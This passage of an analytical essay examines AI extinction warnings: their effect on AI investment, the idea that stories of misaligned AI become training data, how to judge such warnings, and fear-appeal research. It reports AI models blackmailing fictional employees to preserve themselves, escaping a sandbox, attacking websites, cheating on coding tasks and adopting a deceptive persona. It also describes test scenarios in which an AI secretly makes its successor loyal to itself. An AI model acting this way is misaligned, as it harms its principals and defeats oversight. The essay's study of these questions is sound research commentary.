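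Bender and Hanna are mostly describing motives, and their description fits some people much better than others. They say that nearly all doomers consider AI development a net good, but Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to shut down the research. People trying to sell AI would hardly ask for that. MIRI does depend on donors who share its fears, and such fears attract a lot of money. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. But people who stand to gain financially from a warning may still be right about the danger, and the way to find out is to examine the evidence for the danger itself.

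Becker's claim is about the effects of warnings, so a warner's sincerity does not refute it. But the evidence for the claim is thin. Johnson's most recent example is a Super Bowl commercial in which Amazon's Alexa+ assistant repeatedly kills the actor Chris Hemsworth. Amazon's marketers evidently thought the fear of AI would not hurt sales, but perhaps only because the joke made that fear look silly.

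The New Republic points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion, at a valuation of $380 billion, seventeen days after Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology". The magazine calls the essay a pitch deck as well as a warning. A deal of that size probably takes longer than seventeen days to arrange, and investors could also look at Anthropic's products. The timing still shows that a long public account of how AI might destroy civilisation did not frighten them off. Showing that the account attracted them would require more direct evidence, such as investors saying that the warnings had persuaded them.

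Some warners shape their material for effect, though not necessarily for investors. Anthropic's researchers built the test in which Claude blackmailed fictional employees. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment-science team as saying that they wanted "something to describe to policymakers" that would be visceral enough to make the risk feel real. Futurism's *Blame Game* is harsher about such demonstrations, arguing that the more threatening the problem, the sooner AI companies can sell their own solutions, though both accounts could be true of the same experiment.

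### Companies founded by worried people

There is better evidence that warnings helped create AI companies. Landau-Taylor (2025) presents it in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay for Palladium Magazine. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, donated to Yudkowsky's institute, now called MIRI, and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn, another major donor to the cause, also invested early. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a Future of Life Institute conference, and months later they helped found OpenAI.

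Funding continued in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million and Holden Karnofsky took a seat on its board. In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic, citing concerns about alignment. Anthropic soon received $500 million from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, was a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that had taken up AI risk. From 2015 the movement also invited the heads of AI laboratories to recruit at its conferences.

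Landau-Taylor says people foresaw this. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the campaign to raise awareness, one of them the head of MIRI at the time, whether the campaign might inspire people to speed up the research. He recalls that both thought this entirely plausible and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm. This is one man's memory, but Altman has confirmed the general point, writing on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

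To recruit builders, a warning has to present superintelligence as inevitable but the deaths as possibly avoidable. "Superintelligence will kill everyone who lets it exist" gives nobody a reason to start a company. The founders also had to believe that somebody would build it anyway and that a careful builder might make it safe. Amodei's essay combines these two beliefs. A warning that presents both superintelligence and the deaths as avoidable, or both as unavoidable, gives a worried engineer much less reason to build.

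Belief in a race can also spread by itself, much like Merton's rumour about the bank. Each company hurries because it expects the others to hurry, which confirms the others' expectation in turn. *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* lists suggested cases, including *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that forecast a contest between the United States and China. Nothing there shows that the essay changed what either government did.

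### What would have happened without the warnings

Landau-Taylor concludes that the doomers "have caused exactly the fate they claim they want to prevent". His history doesn't establish that much. Google and Facebook were already investing in neural networks when DeepMind was small, and they had the computers and staff to continue without help from worried donors. But Google had built capable chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT and had kept them from the public, so OpenAI probably sped up the race. I think the warnings brought the race forward by some years and changed who was in it, but did not create it.

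Whether that made extinction more likely depends on what else the warnings did. Take some invented figures. Suppose that without any warnings there would have been a 60% chance that somebody built superintelligence by a given date, and a 50% chance that it would then kill everyone. The risk by that date would have been

0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, or 30%.

Suppose the warnings raised the chance of building to 80%, but also produced enough safety research to cut the danger from 50% to 35%. The risk would then be

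0.80 × 0.35 = 0.28, or 28%,

and the warnings would have done slightly more good than harm. If the research cut the danger only to 40%, the risk would be 32% and they would have done harm. The break-even point is 37.5%. Landau-Taylor writes almost entirely about the chance of building, and nobody has good figures for either.

The replies to his essay on LessWrong, in a discussion also titled *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, were largely about what he had left out. He had argued that buying time is pointless because American institutions are getting worse. Several readers answered that they wanted the time for technical research, which accumulates even when governments decline. Others said he had treated a quarrelsome collection of people as one movement with one plan. The person who posted the essay there disagreed with many parts of it but called it the best sociological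 account of these efforts they had seen.

Landau-Taylor expects the mistake to happen again with governments. If activists persuade Washington that AI is the key to the future, he says, it will fund the technology for military purposes, as it has done with every powerful new technology for a century. One reader replied that government money could favor safety instead. The reader estimated that the world was spending about $0.1 billion a year on AI safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable, so an extra $10 billion could increase safety spending a hundredfold but capability spending by only 5%. This is a fair point about what governments could do, but it doesn't show that they would do it.

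He also likens the doomers to environmentalists whose opposition to nuclear power led to the building of coal plants, but this comparison counts against him. If so, those environmentalists did hold back the technology they warned about. Their mistake was to overlook what would replace it, which is different from inspiring people to build more reactors.

### How a warning becomes training data

A large language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. Developers then use post-training to make it behave as a helpful assistant. In 2025 Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that a model trained to predict essays about AIs with bad goals may become more likely to adopt bad goals. When someone tells it that it is an AI, it may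 act the way AIs usually do in such writing.

One suggestive case comes from Anthropic, which reported that during training Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's published research, probably because it had been trained on the transcripts. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes this case but quotes Turner calling the general idea "pretty hypothetical".

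Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) reported the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI in the training data. They then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios and asked which of two actions, one aligned and one misaligned, an AI assistant would take. In one scenario, based on a passage from *AI 2027*, the assistant is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to itself.

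The researchers also wrote millions of synthetic documents, including mock news articles, papers and film plots, in which an AI behaves well or badly in such situations. The documents covered only the scenarios drawn from articles, so that the researchers could test whether any effect would spread to those drawn from textbooks.

| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
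| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus about 1% documents on AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus about 1% documents on AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The extra stories of bad behaviour had a small effect, raising scores by six points on the scenarios they matched and not at all on the others. Each scenario had two options, so a model picking at random would score 50%. After identical post-training, the model trained on these stories made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained only on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added the stories only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm remained after post-training.

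Removing text about AI had a larger effect, but the filter took out 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including general discussion of AI and fiction about evil machines such as HAL 9000. We therefore can't tell from the improvement how much of the harm came from extinction warnings.

The good stories made by far the biggest difference, and the effect lasted. With a prompt telling the post-trained models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these stories chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Many of the stories describe an AI that considers doing something harmful and decides against it, so the model that did better had been trained on descriptions of the temptation as well as the refusal.

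Tice and colleagues acknowledge the experiment's limits. The models answered one question at a time and could not carry out long tasks. The researchers could not afford to repeat each training run from different random starting points, and their post-training was much simpler than what leading companies use.

### Larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, tested the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 of the good stories, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems, with no safety training.

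The copies ranked as expected on scenarios like those of Tice and colleagues, though the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the difference mostly disappeared. Both copies trained on stories about AI did as well as or better than the copy trained on none, and the copy trained on bad stories did best on one test of concern for human wellbeing. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI's researchers think that stories of either kind may make a model more sensitive to the subject of alignment. They also acknowledge that 340 million tokens of stories may have been too few.

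Anthropic's results, by contrast, suggest that good stories about AI can help. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of trials in one test. The longer technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), traces this to a gap in post-training. Anthropic had trained Claude mostly on conversations, so when it had to act on its own, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs. In a related test, Claude also behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Training on fictional stories of admirable AIs, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%.

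These improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI's faded. A commenter in *Claude is now alignment pretrained* suggests this may be because Anthropic tested its improvements only against training aimed at harmlessness. OpenAI's training rewarded solving hard problems, which may change a model's behaviour in other ways.

Anthropic then announced on X that the original source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*. Many readers took this to mean that people who write about dangerous AI are to blame for it.

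The experiments do not show that bad stories caused Claude to blackmail, since good stories can correct a fault that has another cause. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critique whose title uses a slang word for fictions that make themselves real, offers two other explanations. In a scenario that practically invited blackmail, Claude may have copied the many human blackmailers in its training data, or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power. *Story Imprinting* (2026), on how assistants absorb traits from human characters they resemble, makes the first explanation more plausible. Commenters correctly replied that Anthropic had at least shown that pretraining matters, and the critique's author agreed.

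The critique also objects to blaming the writers. If a company knows that certain stories make its models dangerous and trains on them anyway, the company is responsible, since most of the writers had no idea anyone would use their work this way. Kyle O'Brien, one of Tice's co-authors, says his team never called for self-censorship, though people on Twitter read the paper that way too. He thinks the effect is real but does not know whether it is among the more important risks.

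Superintelligence might be a special case. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) observes that people have written a great deal about ordinary chatbots that behave well, while discussion of superintelligent AI focuses on misalignment. If progress is gradual, each model will resemble its well-behaved predecessors, but a model that classified itself as something new might draw on the writing about misalignment instead. No experiment has tested this.

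### What a warner can change

People who worry that their warnings will advertise AI can say less about what superintelligence could do and more about what its makers cannot do, such as explain or reliably control it. Proposing a remedy that would cost the speaker money also helps. But saying less about an AI's powers means giving up the vivid material that Anthropic's researchers wanted for policymakers, and people who run AI companies will not sign a demand for a halt.

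To avoid recruiting builders, a speaker can stop claiming without evidence that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, and can explain why one more careful company would not remove the danger. They can also warn people who could restrain the technology before warning people who could build it. These steps may discourage engineers who would have done useful safety work inside the companies, leaving those jobs to people who worry less. Amodei could not honestly follow this advice, since he believes that others would build it. Some people have gone further and kept quiet. One commenter on Landau-Taylor's essay used to discuss AI only in private, and reflected that this might not have accomplished much but at least had not helped bring about OpenAI. But private conversations cannot build public support for a treaty.

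Staying silent would do very little to reduce the risk from training data. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of stories about AI behaving badly to get their six-point effect. At roughly 1.3 tokens per word, that equals some 42,000 books of 100,000 words each. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, a reply from the group behind *AI 2027*, calls any one piece of writing "a drop in the ocean". It says that companies should clean their data if the problem proves serious. A footnote concedes that text about a specific, named model may be more of a concern, because a later model could identify with the one described. Claude 4's imitation of the published transcripts supports that concern.

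Researchers who publish long records of a real model misbehaving therefore have the most reason to be careful. They can ask AI companies to leave those records out of training, or try to block the programs that collect text from the web, as a commenter on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data* recommends. Blocking is unreliable and makes the work harder to find for anyone who searches with AI. Writers of general warnings can describe an AI that recognises the harmful option and refuses it, alongside the one that takes over. This adds a few pages, and it weakens the warning if readers conclude that the AI will probably choose well.

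## How to judge a warning when the disaster has not come

Suppose some months have passed since the engineer warned the town about the cracked dam, and the dam is still standing. She may have been wrong about the crack. The town may have repaired the dam because of her warning, or a dry winter may have kept an unrepaired dam from failing. Or it may be too early to tell, because she was worried about the spring floods and it is only February. All four explanations fit an undamaged town, so anyone who wants to judge her has to find out what repairs people made, how much rain fell, when she expected the flood and how deep the crack goes. Jonas's defence of alarmists applies to her only if somebody acted on the warning.

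People can only ever judge a warning of human extinction while the disaster has not happened, because nobody would be left afterward to confirm that the warning was correct.

### Deuteronomy, Hananiah and Maimonides

Ancient Israel had a similar problem with people who claimed to speak for God. Under the test in Deuteronomy 18:21–22, if a prophet announces something in God's name and it does not happen, God did not send the message, and nobody need fear the prophet. The test doesn't help people decide what to do before the event. Applied strictly, it would also make Jonah a false prophet, because he announced that Nineveh would be overthrown in forty days and it was not.

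Jeremiah 28 describes two prophets arguing over a forecast that nobody could check yet. Babylon had carried off a king of Judah, many of his people and the vessels of the Jerusalem temple. The prophet Hananiah announced that God would break Babylon's power and bring them all back within two years. Jeremiah, who expected much worse to come, answered "Amen" and said he hoped so. But he pointed out that earlier prophets had foretold war, disaster and plague, and said people should accept a prophet of peace as God's messenger only when his words came true.

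Jeremiah was asking for more proof of good news than of bad. That makes sense when false reassurance does more harm than a false alarm. A city that believed Hananiah might have rebelled against an army it could not beat. Jeremiah then told Hananiah that he would die within the year, and Hananiah did. In a story from the Jerusalem Talmud, Hananiah died on the last day of the year, after telling his sons to hide his death until the next day so that Jeremiah would look like a fraud.

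The trick would have proved nothing under the rule Maimonides set out in the twelfth century. In his legal code, the Mishneh Torah, he wrote that if a prophet foretells a death, a famine or a war and it does not happen, the failure does not discredit him. God is merciful, and the people may have repented, as the Ninevites did, or God may have postponed the punishment, as he did for Hezekiah. But a prophet who promises good fortune in God's name is false if any part of it does not happen.

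Maimonides explained elsewhere why God never withdraws a public promise of good. If God did, a prophet could always blame a failed promise on the people's sins, and nobody could test him. This rule keeps the test usable, but it is hard to reconcile with the potter's house passage in Jeremiah 18, where God says he will take back the good he intended for a nation that turns to evil.

The drawback is that threats become very hard to refute. Other people can look for evidence of repentance, but mercy and postponement can excuse any failed threat, even when nobody has changed. The modern equivalents are "we were lucky" and "it is still too early". Maimonides limited this problem by refusing to let threats establish a prophet's reputation. A prophet had to earn trust through predictions that could be proved wrong, and it is reasonable to ask the same of people who warn of AI extinction.

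### How much a quiet year should change your mind

Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows why it matters whether anyone acted. Suppose the townspeople start at even odds that the crack is dangerous. If it is, the chance of a flood this year is 80% without repairs and 20% with them. If it isn't, the chance is 1%, from some other cause. The year ends without a flood.

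If nobody repaired the dam, the probability that the crack was dangerous is now

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.10 / 0.595 ≈ 17%.

If the town did the repairs, it is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.40 / 0.895 ≈ 45%.

If an engineer warns that a crack in a dam is dangerous and nobody repairs it, a year without a failure is strong evidence of a false alarm. If the crack is repaired, such a year is very weak evidence of one, because a repaired dam will probably hold whether or not the crack was dangerous. It should still slightly lower belief in the danger, so the engineer can say that it doesn't refute her warning, but not that it proves her right.

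People often will not know whether the repairs worked. If the townspeople think there is an even chance that the work was useless, a dangerous crack would have had a 50% chance of causing a flood, so their belief in the danger should fall to about 34% when no flood comes.

When the danger is due matters as much as whether anyone acted on the warning. If the 80% risk is spread evenly over ten years, one quiet year without repairs should lower belief in the warning only from 50% to about 46%. If the danger comes only from the spring floods, a quiet February should not lower it at all. Yudkowsky and Soares's warning is like the spring flood case, because they expect everyone to die after somebody builds superintelligence, and both they and their critics predict survival until then.

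The example also differs from human extinction in that the townspeople could have watched a flood from the hills, whereas nobody would be left to observe extinction. Philosophers disagree about how much people can learn from their own survival when they could not have observed anything else.

### The charge that AI doom is unfalsifiable

Matthew Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize, who think the automation of the economy is inevitable, have also attacked the argument that AI will cause human extinction. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that makes testable predictions about AI systems that come before superintelligence, rather than for an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. They call a theory that makes predictions only about superintelligence "functionally unfalsifiable", and they think the method behind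 it is closer to theology than to science.

Barnett and colleagues' main example is Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its goals, because developers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say this about anybody: a coworker who brings cookies might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody believes that without specific evidence. The comparison assumes part of what is in dispute, however, because people know from long experience that coworkers seldom poison one another, and they have no such experience with machines that can outwit them.

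Yudkowsky and Soares do cite evidence from existing systems, including Claude's blackmail, models that cheat on coding tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They say these cases look just like what their theory of alien drives predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all distinctly human, so these cases are evidence against the theory. They also say that the theory would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely if ever catch them doing. These are good objections, but they fit badly with the title's charge that the theory is unfalsifiable, since evidence can't count against an unfalsifiable theory.

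The charge could still apply to the way Yudkowsky and Soares defend the theory, if they treat bad behaviour as confirmation and dismiss all good behaviour as acting. If finding something would make a theory more probable, then looking properly and not finding it must make the theory at least slightly less probable. So if blackmail counts as evidence of alien drives, a long run of models that refuse to blackmail anyone, in tests they cannot recognise as tests, has to count against such drives.

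After a reader reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter replied that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, because dangerous behaviour may not appear, or may be easy to counter, until systems become very capable. That is a fair reason to worry before there is empirical evidence, as an engineer may worry about a bridge from its drawings, but a much weaker reason to be almost certain of disaster.

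It also matters which rival view a warning is compared with. People who expected capable, general AI agents within their lifetimes took a real risk of being wrong, and they have been proved right against anyone who thought such machines were centuries away. But Barnett and his co-founders also expect very powerful AI. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about the final outcome, and their own forecast, that developers will keep finding and fixing faults, is just as untested. Their view does include a claim about the present, that successive models have become far more controllable. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in summer 2026, which counts somewhat against that claim, though no one has suggested that the agents were trying to kill anybody.

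### What a reader can check early

A warner's predictions about the years before the disaster are the best place to start, but the warner deserves little credit for predicting something that was already common knowledge or had already happened. Some people credit Yudkowsky's institute with foreseeing that AI systems would find unintended ways to score well. A commenter under the repost of Barnett and colleagues objected that researchers had known this long before, and cited a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle. The researchers rewarded a learning program for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

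Researchers can also look for the mechanism behind a warning before the disaster comes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that training gives AI systems goals their developers did not choose. Researchers can test this on models too weak to be dangerous, by training a model towards one goal and seeing what it pursues in unfamiliar situations. If models reliably kept to the intended goal, even as they became more capable, that would seriously weaken this part of the argument.

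Dated forecasts are easier to check than undated ones, but forecasters must state their assumptions. A forecast of disaster "by 2030, unless governments slow development" includes its exception from the start. If the forecaster first mentions that exception in 2031, they may have invented it to save face. Forecasters should also say what they learned when they change a date or a probability. If they keep postponing the disaster by a year without giving a reason, the audience learns only that the last date was wrong.

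Betting can force people to be this specific, though extinction is awkward to bet on because the winner could not collect. Two commenters on the forum discussed a way round this, in which the sceptic would pay the worried person $1,000 now. If the world had not changed beyond recognition by the end of 2034, the worried person would repay $2,000, adjusted for the growth of world share prices. Such a bet is a good test of whether people believe what they say, but it would not show who was right for another eight years.

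### The record of AI 2027

The most closely checked AI warning is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research and approaches superintelligence, and it has two endings. In the "race" ending, development continues at full speed and the AIs eventually kill everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company pulls back and a small group of people stays in control. Because the outcome depends on a choice, the scenario is a conditional warning despite the year in its title.

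Kokotajlo and colleagues said that their goal was "predictive accuracy" and that they were not recommending or urging anything. They also hoped to start a broad conversation about how to "steer toward positive futures". These aims can conflict, as they did for the engineer choosing what to announce. In July 2026 they dealt with this by publishing a separate plan, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which describes an international deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. They call the plan "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". Axios' *First look* (2026) reported their view that people cannot stave off superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

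The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to match people at nearly everything, but it was never a firm date. Their medians, the dates by which they thought this was as likely as not to have happened, were somewhat later. They added a note saying so in November 2025, after many readers had misunderstood.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, by the middle of 2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. They also admitted an error in one of their original graphs. Progress looked on schedule against the corrected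 curve but a third too slow against the published one. By July, with more data, they had raised the overall figure to about 75%.

Their forecasts moved in both directions. By the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for when coding would be automated had moved later, to late 2029. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought it back to mid-2028. The largest change came on 10 November. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for some 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expected AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", and they called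 for a pause.

This is a much better record than most warnings have. The authors made predictions that could fail, published the failures and explained each revision. But they assessed their own predictions, and the November revision relies heavily on a single report about one company. That report's authors would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Lifland and colleagues also acknowledged that even their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had put the chance of such an acceleration under 4%. They looked for the fault in their model and reached no firm conclusion. Badly underestimating the danger is still an error, and the model could overestimate it next time.

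The marks also concern how fast AI is improving, and provide almost no evidence about whether it would kill anyone. A reader who finds the scenario ahead of schedule in 2027 will have good reason to trust it about speed, but will need other evidence before accepting the race ending.

### Dalrymple's lower estimate

Some researchers have become much less worried. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he found current models better aligned than he had expected and was optimistic about using weaker, trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones.

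A lower estimate can mean that the danger was always smaller than people thought, or that people have responded to it. Dalrymple's revision is of the first kind, because his new figure assumes no further progress on alignment. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives nearly the same figure, but his depends on people heeding the warning. He has written that the risk from misaligned AI could fall to 7% if governments found the will to coordinate and spent heavily on safety.

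Dalrymple's estimate fell from 45% to 6.5%, taking the middle of each range. A drop that large means treating the new evidence as about twelve times more likely if humanity is going to survive than if it isn't. Friendly behaviour in today's models could justify this if models that were going to lead to disaster would usually misbehave by now. But if those models would behave just as well until humans could no longer control them, the same evidence should hardly change anyone's estimate.

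Several researchers who are pleased with recent progress doubt that it has tested the hardest part. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models are not really superhuman yet. Greenblatt expects many methods to start failing once models are superhuman. Dalrymple made his revision half a year before the attack on Hugging Face, but his reasons are specific enough for others to check against what has happened since, which is not possible with most estimates of doom.

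### Whether the hearers have changed course

The year 2026 was the first in which leading AI companies visibly held back their own work.

OpenAI acted first. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the isolated environment in which developers test it. OpenAI paused again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing its tasks. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security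 concerns*).

In a January essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called even a substantial slowdown untenable. By September he had changed his position considerably, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. In late November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Lotz (2026) treats the announcement as a sequel to the September essay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

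The length of a pause is a poor measure of what it achieves. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the six-week delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's research would continue, though he thought this figure slightly too low. He was more impressed by Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one. He estimated that keeping this up would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months. These figures are rough because they come from a model that had just failed to predict what happened in November, but a company could plausibly stop one large training run without slowing down much.

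Governments have done less. On 29 September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors may catch dangerous practices, and a government that wanted a slowdown would need people like them, but hiring them does not slow AI development. A few days before the signing, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reported. The same week he agreed with President Xi Jinping of China to share information about AI dangers.

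It is also uncertain how much of this the warnings caused. OpenAI paused after its own systems had misbehaved, so it may have been responding to those problems rather than to the warnings. Anthropic says that no incident prompted its delay. The reason for a pause doesn't matter when judging whether the danger has fallen, but it matters a great deal to any claim that the warnings worked.

### What would meet the condition in each warning

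People can tell whether a warning has been heeded only if they know what it called for. The warnings discussed so far call for very different things.

| Warning | What would meet its condition | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | An enforced worldwide halt to work that could lead to superintelligence, until people can build it in a very different way | Unmet |
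| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | A prohibition that lasts until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public strongly supports it | Unmet |
| AI Futures Project | An international deal that slows development and makes AI research public | Unmet, though the American and Chinese leaders have agreed to share information |
| Amodei | Careful building, under laws that require testing, outside evaluators and waiting periods | Partly met by voluntary steps; he is still asking for the laws |
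| Coxon | AI companies stop racing towards self-improving superintelligence | Short pauses, but the race goes on |
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Governments and companies treat extinction as a global priority | Arguable, since the statement sets no threshold |
| Harari, in *Nexus* | People do not "mishandle" AI | Impossible to say |

The same event can therefore count as heeding one warning and ignoring another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk from AI depends on how people build and govern it, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. On that view, audits and waiting periods meet part of the warning's condition. To Yudkowsky and Soares, the same measures would mean only that a company takes six weeks longer to build the same thing. Lifland's view is between these two. He welcomes the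 waiting periods but thinks making the risk very small would take many years and therefore require an agreement with China.

Vague conditions make a warning hard to prove wrong. If AI goes well, Harari can say that people handled it properly, and if it goes badly, he can say that they mishandled it. Yudkowsky and Soares give a much more specific condition. If a company builds superintelligence with anything like present methods and people are still alive and well years later, they were wrong, and they can't claim that a pause or accord prevented the disaster.

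But if governments adopt their treaty and it holds, nobody will run that test. People would have to judge the warning as they would judge an engineer's warning about a dam that the town has since replaced, by examining what is left of the old wall. For AI, that would mean continuing to study how training shapes the goals of weaker systems. The treaty would give researchers time to do this, and their findings would help governments decide whether to keep the treaty.

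## What conditional and fatalistic messages do to their audiences

The people of Nineveh put on sackcloth and Anders's carpenter offered to help with the ark, but these responses come from stories, whose writers could choose how the audience reacted. Psychologists have tested real audiences since the 1950s, mostly with messages about smoking, disease and dangerous driving. Climate researchers have since run similar experiments, and a handful of studies now concern AI.

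### Fear and the belief that something will help

Health researchers use the term "fear appeal" for a message that stresses the harm people will suffer if they do not follow its advice. The extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992, is one of the most widely used theories of how such messages work. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, which reports a trial of stories meant to prevent heavy drinking, describes two ways a frightened audience can respond. People can deal with the threat by doing what the message recommends (danger control), or they can deal with the unpleasant feeling instead, for example by resisting the message (fear control).

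Two beliefs influence which response people have. Response efficacy is the belief that the remedy would work, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out. People below the cracked dam may agree that a new wall would hold back the water and still do nothing, because they cannot imagine building one. Someone who announces fated doom denies that any remedy would work. Yudkowsky, by contrast, named a remedy in TIME that he thought could work but did not expect anyone to adopt.

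*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. On average, the frightening messages shifted people 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction, relative to the comparison group. If responses follow a bell curve, about 61% of the people who saw the frightening message were more persuaded than the average person in the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

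| Type of message | Samples | Effect, in standard deviations | More persuaded than the comparison average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All fear appeals | 248 | 0.29 | 61% |
| With a statement that the remedy works or is within reach | 92 | 0.43 | 67% |
| Without such a statement | 154 | 0.21 | 58% |
| Recommending a one-time action | 82 | 0.43 | 67% |
| Recommending a repeated action | 166 | 0.21 | 58% |

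Messages that reassured people about the remedy had about twice the effect of messages that did not. Some theorists had predicted that frightening people without such reassurance would make them less willing to act. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no sign of this on average, although a few small experiments in their collection showed it.

This finding is weaker evidence about fated doom than it seems, because a fear appeal by definition recommends something, so the collection contains no messages saying that nothing can help. The 154 samples without reassurance are closer to Jonah's sermon, which did not state the remedy. Smokers who read only that smoking kills, for example, already know that they could stop. The figure of 0.21 therefore estimates how people respond to a warning that offers no reassurance about the remedy, and it should not be used to predict how they respond when told that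 no remedy exists.

The studies that mentioned a remedy may also have differed from the rest in other ways. Experiments that deliberately vary the remedy avoid this problem. In one of the larger experiments, by Wong and Cappella (2009), a threatening message had an effect of 0.81 when it came with strong reassurance and no effect when the reassurance was weak. Each comparison included nearly 280 people.

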